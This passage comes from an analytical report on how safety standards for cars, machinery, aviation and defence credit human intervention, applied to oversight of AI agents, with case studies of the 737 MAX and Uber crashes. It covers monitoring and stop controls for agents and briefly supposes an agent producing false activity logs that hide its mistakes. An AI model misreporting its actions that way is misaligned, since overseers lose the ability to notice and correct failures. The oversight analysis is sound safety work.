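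A realistic trial would hide the mistakes among ordinary work at roughly their natural rate. If one action in a thousand is a mistake, a trial with 299 mistakes involves 299,000 actions, and a reviewer who checked 200 a day would need about six working years. The company could spread the work over many reviewers, which would also give a better sample of reviewers, or plant mistakes more densely and accept that the result will probably overstate how many mistakes reviewers catch.

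Engineers can also measure what people can handle and design the system to stay within that limit. In Monkhouse's example for engine control, the car must not exceed the acceleration the driver asked for by more than 1.5 meters per second squared for longer than one second. For cars with a motor in each wheel, studies of driver responses led to a limit of 30 kilowatts per tonne on the difference in power between a pair of motors. Beyond that, a safety mechanism corrects the motors or shuts them down.

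A company could do the same with an agent that issues refunds. Suppose trials show that staff need up to ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, and the company can tolerate a loss of $5,000. The company should then cap refunds at $500 a minute. Because the cap is built in, it would not lower the agent's grade.

### The argument for lowering a tier

ISO rates controllability as a single quantity. Written out in full, the argument that a deployment needs less assurance because a person will step in has six premises:

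1. Someone has the job of watching the system and is paying attention.
2. That person notices the failure.
3. The person knows the right response.
4. There is enough time to carry it out.
5. The person has the authority and the means to stop or undo the harm.
6. The failure does not itself weaken any of these.

A conventional car comes close to guaranteeing most of these premises. It does not move without a driver, who feels a pull on the steering at once and has practiced the response on every trip. The driver can reach the wheel and brake pedal and needs no manager's approval to use them. Time varies more from one hazard to another than the other premises do, and manufacturers sometimes design for it. Monkhouse notes that cruise control failures are normally easy to control if the driver has enough space and time, and that manufacturers generally help to ensure this by disabling the feature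 below a minimum speed, which keeps it out of slow traffic.

The argument is demanding because an AI deployment has to establish each premise separately. Saying that "a human is in the loop" usually supports only the first half of premise 1, that someone has the job. It doesn't show whether that person is attentive, can recognize a bad action, or has the authority to stop a process that belongs to another department.

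The first five premises are steps in a chain, and the chance that the person averts the harm is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 77% of the time, which is C3 and earns no credit. C2 requires about 98% at every step, and C1 about 99.8%. A deployment can therefore look well supervised at each step and still not qualify for a lower tier. Strong steps also cannot make up for a weak one. If the reviewer notices only 80% of failures, the chance of averting the harm cannot exceed 80%, even with perfect training and an instant stop control.

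Premise 6 requires the company to make all the other estimates for the moment when the system has failed, not for a normal day. In Becker and colleagues' example of an unwanted turn, the driver's chances depend on whether the steering still works. Likewise, when an agent produces false activity logs, that mistake also reduces the chance that anyone will notice it.

The premises also show where assessors disagree. If one assessor rates an agent C1 and another rates it C3, they may agree that the staff are competent and differ only over whether the staff have ten seconds or ten minutes to intervene. They can settle that by measuring the time, whereas seniority would probably decide a dispute over the overall rating.

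### Oversight duties, stop buttons and controllable AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interrupting them. The Act also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Complying with these duties helps establish that someone is assigned to oversee the system, knows what to do and has the authority to do it. But the Act does not set a success rate comparable to ISO's 90% or 99%, so a company can appoint a qualified overseer and still have no grounds for a C2 rating.

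A stop button lets someone halt a system once they have decided to, but it doesn't help them notice the failure, and pressing it can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping it halfway may leave both of them wrong.

ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) uses the car standard's term in a sense closer to its control-theory meaning. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. The system must be able to represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The controller acts through "control points", which can be software functions, physical switches or subsystems that receive signals.

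ISO/IEC fairly describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The two conditions support the premises about noticing the failure and having the means to stop it, but they do not establish that anybody is watching. An agent with excellent logs and a reliable off switch would meet both conditions even at night in an empty office. The same agent would be C3 under the car standard's definition if the harm would be complete before anyone arrived.

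The reverse mismatch is also possible. If a car's electronic throttle sticks and stops responding to all commands, it would be "out of control" under ISO/IEC because it can no longer execute instructions. The driver may still avoid a crash by braking, so the event could be C1 or C2 under ISO 26262.

Under the specification, the controller can be any authorized external agent, including a program that monitors the AI system and shuts it down. Such a program may be very useful, and faster than any person, but it is a fallback (a technical means of reaching a safe state without human action). A company that describes its agent as "controllable" in ISO/IEC's sense has therefore not yet given a reason to lower the tier on the basis of human control.

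### Two hard cases

Suppose an employee reviews every change that an agent makes to a company's prices. The employee has the training, the time and a reject button, and has approved all 5,000 changes this year. The word "ability" in ISO's definition suggests that the agent's mistakes are controllable, since the employee could have rejected any of them. The RESPONSE 3 trials point to the opposite reading, because a driver who could have braked to avoid a crash but did not counts as a failure. This second reading is better for setting a tier because an unused ability prevents no harm, although it may matter a good deal in deciding who is to blame.

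The record of 5,000 approvals does not show whether the employee would catch a bad change. The employee may have rejected nothing because every change was correct, or because they had stopped reading. The company could find out by planting mistakes and checking whether the employee rejects them. Until it does, the cautious rating is C3.

The other case is harm that people can undo but not prevent. An agent deletes a customer database in two seconds, and an engineer restores it from a backup an hour later. Car engineers rarely have to decide whether such harm counts as controllable, because nobody can reverse a broken spine. ISO's definition of controllability refers to avoiding a *specified* harm, and the deletion could cause two. Nobody could have avoided the hour without service, but the engineer did avoid the permanent loss of the data by acting in time. The company should rate them as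 separate hazardous events.

This example assumes a severity scale that covers economic loss, with the outage rated S1, the permanent loss S3, and exposure E3 for both. The outage is C3 because nobody can react in two seconds, so its ratings add up to 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, or ASIL A. If nearly every engineer would restore the data correctly, the permanent loss is C1, and its ratings add up to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, also ASIL A. A careless assessor might treat the deletion as one event and count the backup twice, lowering severity to S1 because the backup exists and controllability to C1 because an engineer can use it. The sum would then be 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, which is QM.

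Reversibility therefore supports a lower controllability class only for the lasting harm, and only if the six premises hold for the repair. Someone has to discover the deletion before the backups expire, and the agent must not have been able to delete the backups too. If the harm can't be repaired, as when an agent publishes medical records and strangers copy them, people have to prevent it in whatever time the agent leaves them.

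## Credit for human intervention in machinery, defence and aviation

IEC 61508, from which the car standard derives, also lets assessors lower a tier because people may escape the harm. It describes a risk graph, a decision tree that leads to a Safety Integrity Level from four judgments: how bad the consequence would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could avoid the hazardous event, and how likely the event is. Assessors can rate avoidance only as possible under certain conditions or as almost impossible. In the standard's example graph, rating it as possible lowers the required level by one.

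Assessors must consider whether anyone supervises the process, how skilled the supervisors are, how fast the danger develops, how easily people can recognize and escape it, and what experience with similar equipment shows. The guidance in IEC 61511, the standard for chemical plants and other process industries, sets firmer conditions. Something must alert the operator that the safety system has failed. The operator must have an independent way to shut the process down, or everyone must be able to reach safety. The time between the alert and the hazardous event must be more than an hour or definitely be sufficient. An AI agent that deletes a database in two seconds would fail the time condition, however good its supervisor was.

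ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machines, uses performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). The assessor determines the level by choosing between two values each for severity, exposure and the possibility of avoiding the hazard. Avoidance counts as possible only if there is a realistic chance of escaping the harm or greatly reducing it, and it always lowers the level by one. For a potentially fatal hazard that workers face often, the level falls from e to d.

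In a factory, it is often the person in danger who avoids the harm. A worker can step back from a slowly closing gate but not from a press that shuts in a fraction of a second. Many people whom an AI system could harm have no chance to protect themselves. For example, someone whose benefit claim an agent wrongly rejects may not know that an agent was involved.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, apply IEC 61508 to AI. They treat the control system as a black box, so an AI system gets its integrity level by the same methods as any other controller. But they expect that an assistance system will normally need no integrity level if a human can always override it. That is a much larger reduction than the one step in the risk graph. A means of overriding the system meets only part of one of the six premises that such a reduction needs.

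### The single scale of the 1994 car guidelines

The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a British industry group, relied on controllability even more heavily in its *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software* (1994). Assessors placed each failure in one of five categories, which match those of the European DRIVE projects, and the category determined the integrity level:

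| Category | Human response and likely outcome | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | No human response can influence the outcome, which is probably extremely severe | 4 |
| Difficult to control | A mature response may help in favorable circumstances; the outcome is probably very severe | 3 |
| Debilitating | A sensible response usually works; the outcome is at worst severe | 2 |
| Distracting | A normal response limits the outcome to minor harm | 1 |
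| Nuisance only | The failure does not normally affect safety | 0 |

Controllability was therefore the only rating, but each category also describes how bad the outcome is likely to be. The scale works as long as the failures that are hardest to control are also the most harmful. If nobody can control a failure that causes only bruises, its controllability points to level 4 and its severity to level 1. The scale also has no separate place for exposure. ISO 26262 later rated severity, exposure and controllability separately, which lets a reader see how much of a low grade comes from the driver's ability to control the failure.

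### Control categories in US military software

The US Department of Defense grades the software's authority instead of the operator's ability. Because software failure rates are so hard to estimate, the department's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, combines severity with the degree of control that the software has over hazardous hardware. It defines five control categories:

1. **Autonomous.** The software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can detect a failure and intervene safely in time.
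2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also covers displays that require an operator to act immediately to prevent an accident.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues commands that a separate controlling entity must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms protect against every defined hazardous condition. Some software that informs critical decisions also belongs here if it has the same kind of protection.
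4. **Influential.** The software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator doing anything.
5. **No safety impact.** The software neither controls anything relevant to safety nor provides information about it.

The matrix gives a Software Criticality Index, on which 1 is the most demanding level:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
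|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the 2012 text, "catastrophic" covers a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The index sets the "level of rigor", meaning how deeply developers must analyze and test the software. At index 1, they analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2, they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

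A program can skip these tasks, but it must document the resulting risk. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the program manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk.

These rules give little credit for human involvement. A system that warns an operator to act at once is in category 2, so for a catastrophic hazard it needs the same rigor as fully autonomous software. Adding a person who must approve each command does not by itself move the software to category 3, because that category also requires redundant, independent protection. Software cannot be placed in category 4 if an accident will follow unless the operator acts. Software with any influence on a catastrophic hazard never gets less rigor than index 3 requires, whereas under ISO 26262 a C0 rating reduces even a potentially fatal event to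 QM.

The standard has weaknesses. In its note on urgent displays, the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs, so taken literally, the operator is always too late or only just in time. The intended meaning is presumably the reverse. More seriously, the categories include no success rate for operators, so an assessor could credit an intervention that nobody has tested. Another part of the standard partly makes up for this by requiring programs to verify that their chosen protective measures are effective. It also ranks these measures, with redesign first, warning devices fourth, and procedures and training last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

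### Extending the military scheme to AI

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) kept the standard's name and number while the department considered a larger revision. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that an edition called 882F would follow if the department approved it. Their companion briefing, *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering* (2024), lists a lesson on an "AI/Machine Learning Safety Function Criticality Index", which suggests the department intends to keep the method and adapt the index.

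The Army has a more detailed scale of AI authority, which Mutuel (2024) describes in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*. Its three levels are assistance to humans, human-AI teaming, and advanced automation. The top level separates decisions that a human can override from those that nobody can. The Army's aviation and missile safety office expected to assess systems up to and including those whose decisions a human can override, and had begun updating its rules on severity, control authority and level of rigor for AI. The rigor itself may also need to change, because reading source code reveals little about what a trained model will do. A Navy briefing by Nagy (2022), *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, set out fourteen AI-specific tasks across five stages of development.

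Outside the military, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts the standard's four severity classes to failures of AI agents. A catastrophic failure, which compromises the whole process, halts automated processing. A critical failure, such as a materially wrong result, requires human review before anyone relies on the output. Severity determines how much human attention a failure gets, so the expected attention does not reduce the severity. But the scheme sorts failures after monitoring detects them, and does not use the control categories to decide how much assurance an agent needs beforehand.

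The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* requires confidence in a system to match the reliance placed on it, but provides no scale of dependability and leaves risk owners to judge the evidence.

### Crew response in aircraft certification

Civil aviation has no separate rating for the human. Assessors classify each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, and the class sets the Design Assurance Level:

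| Effect of the failure | Assurance level | Approximate tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One in a billion hours |
| Hazardous | B | One in 10 million hours |
| Major | C | One in 100,000 hours |
| Minor | D | One in 1,000 hours |
| No effect | E | No target |

The rates come from the comparison in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, which treats them as rough guides, but they still show how much the class matters. Moving a failure from catastrophic to major makes the tolerable rate 10,000 times higher, while going from ASIL D to ASIL B in a car raises it only tenfold on the same rough comparison.

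The severity class of many failures depends on how the pilots are expected to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume in their safety assessments that pilots would respond appropriately. Its advisory circular 25.1309-1A based this permission partly on the manufacturer showing that the controls and warnings were designed to minimize crew errors. Relying on the assumption lowers the severity class, but a reader who sees only the class cannot tell that it depends on the pilots.

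### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If either of two sensors measured too high an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

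The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, examined Boeing's assessment of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, up to its maximum authority, and had rated the hazard "major" in normal flight. The rating meant that the failure should be remote and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload.

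Boeing based its rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognize the stabilizer's movement from the turning trim wheel, the changed flight path or the heavier control column, and would immediately counter the force without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the nose-down inputs continued, pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the memorized procedure, which included setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

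Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the test moved the stabilizer without simulating the faults that could cause the movement. An actual sensor fault would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. Boeing repeated the assessment in 2016, after extending MCAS to lower speeds, and kept the same hazard class.

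The US House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) disclosed that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software, and judged the outcome catastrophic. This was one pilot in one session, but a test pilot who expects trouble should react faster than an airline crew just after takeoff.

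Classing unwanted MCAS activation as "major" also affected the hardware. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a basic rule of civil aircraft design that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had classed unwanted activation as catastrophic, an MCAS that one bad sensor could trigger would have broken this rule. Indonesia's final accident report (2019) concluded that reliance on a single sensor appeared appropriate and met the certification requirements because of incorrect assumptions about the crew and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects. The expected crew reaction therefore justified leaving out a technical protection that would have reduced the need for that reaction.

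#### Three crews and the same fault

The first of the three known flights with this fault landed safely. On a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The crew countered several nose-down movements, and the captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. The problem returned almost immediately when the captain turned the trim back on, so the captain turned the trim off again and the crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer.

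The same aircraft took off with a different crew on October 29. The stick shaker activated and the readings disagreed again. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. They extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

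On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added a description of the fault to the flight manual and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there. Four months later, on March 10, 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after takeoff. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them.

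But by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people aboard.

#### What the investigators concluded

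The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely did not begin the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first unwanted movement. The case is especially clear evidence against the assumption because airline pilots are licensed, trained, at the controls and strongly motivated to survive, and few AI supervisors have all four advantages.

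The car standard rates a fault C2, or "normally controllable", only if at least 90% of people could control it. If 90% of crews could control this fault, the chance that at least two of three crews would fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. This is only a rough check, because three flights on two airlines are not a random sample and investigators studied them because two ended in crashes. But it makes a C2 rating hard to defend for this fault.

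Any blame the pilots share doesn't justify the hazard classification, which had to account for what real crews would do, including their mistakes. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB objected, perhaps rightly, that it gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their use of trim and engine thrust.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, covering the 737 MAX, other large aircraft and foreign regulators, but did not recommend abolishing credit for pilots. Where manufacturers assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure, the NTSB wanted them to consider every alert that might accompany it, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots may not respond as assumed. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, build them into its rules, and require better tools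 for showing pilots which action comes first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

More rigorous checking of the MCAS code would probably not have prevented the crashes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that software meets its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the earlier step of checking whether the requirements cover the hazards, and cite MCAS as an egregious example. Anyone who lowers an AI deployment's tier because people can intervene should therefore test that claim as strictly as the higher tier would require, because the higher tier is the correct one if the claim is false.

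### A discount or a surcharge

Take a failure that could kill and that could arise on almost every trip, as MCAS activation could. None of the ground-based schemes applies to airliners, but running the same failure through each of them shows how differently they treat the human:

| Scheme | If people are expected to cope | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 example risk graph | One level lower | Full level |
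| ISO 13849 | d | e |
| MISRA 1994 | 2, if a sensible response usually works | 4 |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL C at C2, ASIL B at C1 | ASIL D |
| Civil aviation | Level C, if the effect is major | Level A, if it is catastrophic |
| US military standard | Index 1 in category 2 | Index 1 in category 1 |

All but the last require less assurance when a human can intervene. The military standard in effect requires more when the system is autonomous, and in this case the pilots' ability to intervene would not have reduced the required work. Even category 3 would have given index 2, which still requires analysis of the requirements, architecture and design.

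Subtracting one level for good human control can produce the same grid as adding one for its absence. The military scheme differs because assessors grade the software's authority and the independent protections around it, which they can inspect before deployment. To justify subtracting a level for human control, assessors have to predict how people will behave during a failure that may never have happened. A controllability rating can quickly become invalid if a supervisor stops paying attention, but the software's authority stays the same.

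Human oversight can still justify lower assurance requirements if the claimant has to show that it works. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, credits oversight only after tests with planted errors at a realistic workload, and treats the claim as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action. These conditions are close to what the NTSB wanted for pilots, and they reward a company for improving its supervision. Adding requirements instead, as the military matrix does, offers no such reward, because the matrix treats a well-tested operator and an untested one alike if the software's category is the same.

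Requiring more rigor when people cannot intervene can also count against automation that protects them. An automatic brake that acts before any driver could intervene would be in category 1, while a warning light that leaves the braking to the driver would be in category 2 and would need less analysis for a critical hazard. The extra rigor for the brake is reasonable because nobody can correct it if it fires at the wrong moment. But the brake may prevent far more injuries, and a buyer who took the index as a measure of overall danger would wrongly choose the warning light.

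## Controllability when the car drives itself

Carmakers have long had to decide how much credit a driver deserves when the car does part of the driving. SAE International sorts cars into six levels according to how the car and the person share the work:

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Do the rest of the driving |
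| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road at all times and stay engaged |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Take over when asked, but need not watch the road |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Nothing |

Counting on the driver to reduce risk is most doubtful at Levels 2 and 3, where the driver has little to do most of the time but is still the backup.

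### Engaged and disengaged drivers

Becker and colleagues graded their five lane-centering hazards at each automation level from 1 to 5. In principle, a Level 2 driver is always ready to steer if the lane-centering computer loses power without warning. But the analysts knew of several reports that drivers were misusing Level 2 systems despite the warnings in the owner's manual, so they split Level 2 into two cases. In the "engaged" case, the system's design ensures that the driver stays involved in driving. In the "not engaged" case it does not, so they assumed the driver might be distracted and unable to take over at once.

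In a study of lane-departure warnings, disengaged drivers took about 700 milliseconds to start steering after a sound or vibration, which is a measure of how quickly they respond to a signal. Other studies suggested that drivers need about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road, which is closer to the time they need to understand what is happening.

Suppose a car is traveling at 130 kilometers per hour and drifting one degree off course, with 0.9 meters between its side and the lane marking. It moves sideways at 0.63 meters per second and crosses the marking after 1.4 seconds. A driver who steers after 700 milliseconds can keep the car in its lane. If no one steers for 10 seconds, the car will be more than six meters off course.

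The study's grades show how much depends on the driver's attention:

| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, engaged | Level 2, not engaged | Levels 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little steering correction | B | B | D | D |
| Too much steering correction | D | D | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centering | B | B | D | D |
| Faulty handover between driver and system | B | B | D | D |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D |

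At Levels 4 and 5, the handover grade applies only if the car lets a person take control. For four of the five hazards, an engaged driver lowers the grade by two steps. The fifth, too much steering correction, is rated ASIL D even with an engaged driver, probably because the analysts assumed no limit on how hard the system could steer.

The B grades imply great confidence in engaged drivers. A car leaving a divided highway at high speed because of too little steering correction is rated S3 and E4 whether or not the driver is paying attention. The hazard can therefore be ASIL B only if this event is rated C1 or better, which requires at least 99% of drivers to avoid the harm.

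The split is a useful precedent for AI because the credit depends on the product's design, not on instructions in the driver's manual. A company that only instructs its staff to review an agent's work belongs in the "not engaged" column. If its software ensures that they review it, the company has at least a partial case for the lower grade.

Enforcing driver engagement can itself create a hazard. Becker and colleagues consider a system unsafe if it switches itself off because the driver has stopped paying attention, since nobody may then be steering. If the driver may be disengaged, they allow a return to manual control only after a suitable warning period, so the system has to keep steering during that period.

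### How long drivers take to respond

Later research suggests that no single warning time suits every driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, mainly from Level 3 systems. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees. One meta-analysis in the review found study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Data from four manufacturers gave shorter averages, between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but manufacturers' test drivers are probably more alert than their customers.

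Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and controllability depends on the slow drivers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers in heavy traffic, with nothing else to do, took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with such a tail, 90% of these drivers respond within 5.1 seconds and 99% within 7.1 seconds, and a warning of 3.52 seconds would be too short for about 44% of them. Even a 5.1-second warning would not be enough for C2, because the driver's first input only starts the maneuver that avoids the crash.

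In their review, Liang and colleagues report that drivers take over better when a warning gives them more time than they need, but worse when it comes unnecessarily early. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favor warnings that adapt to the driver, allowing the predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

Level 2 drivers often take over without any request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. It analyzes 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and excludes planned maneuvers such as turns. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged.

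In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, or how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Some decrease is natural because braking takes time to work, so these figures do not mean that the takeovers went badly. But a controllability estimate that uses only data up to the takeover will be too optimistic.

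The data cannot show the share of failures that drivers control, because they include only takeovers that happened. Many of these takeovers also come from volunteers using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, who may know more about its limits than most drivers.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's experimental system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed the seconds before the crash.

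The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay its response by one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the operator got an audible alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, looked up about a second before the crash, and braked after it.

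The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator was distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB gave the resulting failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly, and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one some months earlier. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage.

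Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. As with the 737 MAX, the company relied on a human response where a technical protection could have reduced the need for one. One crash cannot show how often operators intervene successfully, but this operator had training, a clear duty, working controls and probably enough time. The operator was not paying attention, though, and Uber had footage that could have revealed this problem before the crash.

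### Why driverless cars get C3

Becker and colleagues rated Level 3 failures C3 because the driver might not be engaged enough to take over promptly and an alert might come too late. At Levels 4 and 5, the car may have no steering wheel or pedals. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for such cars, so they chose C3, the most cautious class. They did not assume that another system in the car would step in, because no rule required one. Schildbach also expects C3 for most events at Level 3 and above, since the person in the car may be blind or may never have learned to drive.

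Once every event is C3, the ASIL depends only on severity and exposure. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written with the truckmaker Scania, explains that the resulting higher grades can extend to components designed for vehicles with drivers once an automated driving system relies on them. Manufacturers then have to reanalyze these components and develop them more rigorously, which raises costs.

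By Schildbach's figures, the target for random hardware failures falls from 100 per billion hours at ASIL B to 10 at ASIL D. A manufacturer can sometimes rely on a part's service record instead of repeating its development, but the permitted incident rate falls from 100 per billion hours at ASIL B to one at ASIL D. With no incidents, showing a rate below 100 per billion hours at 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours of use, or 75,000 cars driven for 400 hours each. Showing a rate below one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours, or 7.5 million such cars.

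Decomposition can reduce this burden, since a manufacturer may be able to keep an older ASIL B part by adding a second, sufficiently independent one. But the independence has to hold in real conditions. In the Scania thesis's example, a camera and a radar cover the same area, and if road spray blinds the camera 40% of the time, the pair is redundant only for the other 60%.

A driverless car also cannot simply switch off a faulty function, because nobody is there to take over and it has to keep driving at least until it can stop safely. Engineers call a system "fail-operational" if it keeps its essential functions after a first fault. Becker and colleagues describe a common design in which three controllers compare their outputs and the two that agree overrule the third. The steering has to survive a fault too, since working controllers cannot keep a car in its lane if its only steering motor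 has failed. One possible backup is to turn the car by braking the wheels on one side.

Drivers also detect problems that the car's software misses. The Scania thesis notes that software may detect a short circuit in the entertainment system but not the resulting fire, unless the manufacturer has put a sensor in the right place. A driverless vehicle may also need microphones to locate an approaching ambulance. Removing the driver therefore removes both human detection and human control, but C3 directly accounts only for the loss of human control.

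Remote staff do not fill this gap. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in 2024 that its remote workers answer questions from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car keeps driving itself. Cruise, then a rival, said in 2023 that staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. Such help can free a car stuck behind a delivery van, but a remote worker is unlikely to understand and correct a steering fault within 1.4 seconds. Remote assistance could support a better rating for slow events, such as a stopped car blocking a fire station, if the company measured how quickly its staff responded.

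### Rating the fallback instead of the driver

Under a blanket C3 rating, a driverless truck with an excellent backup system is rated the same as one with none. In June 2026, Shinde and colleagues proposed judging controllability by two properties of the vehicle instead of the driver's reaction. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to pass control to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, without creating new hazards. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. The deadline for the fallback is the fault-tolerant time interval, roughly the time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause.

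The four transferability classes mirror C0 to C3:

| Class | Fallback |
|---|---|
| T0 | Fully redundant, so the function continues without interruption |
| T1 | Reliable but degraded; the vehicle usually reaches a safe place, such as the shoulder, in time |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain; the vehicle may only be able to stop in its lane |
| T3 | Undefined, often unachievable, too late, or dangerous in itself |

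A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 illustrates the last possibility. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but here it caused further injury.

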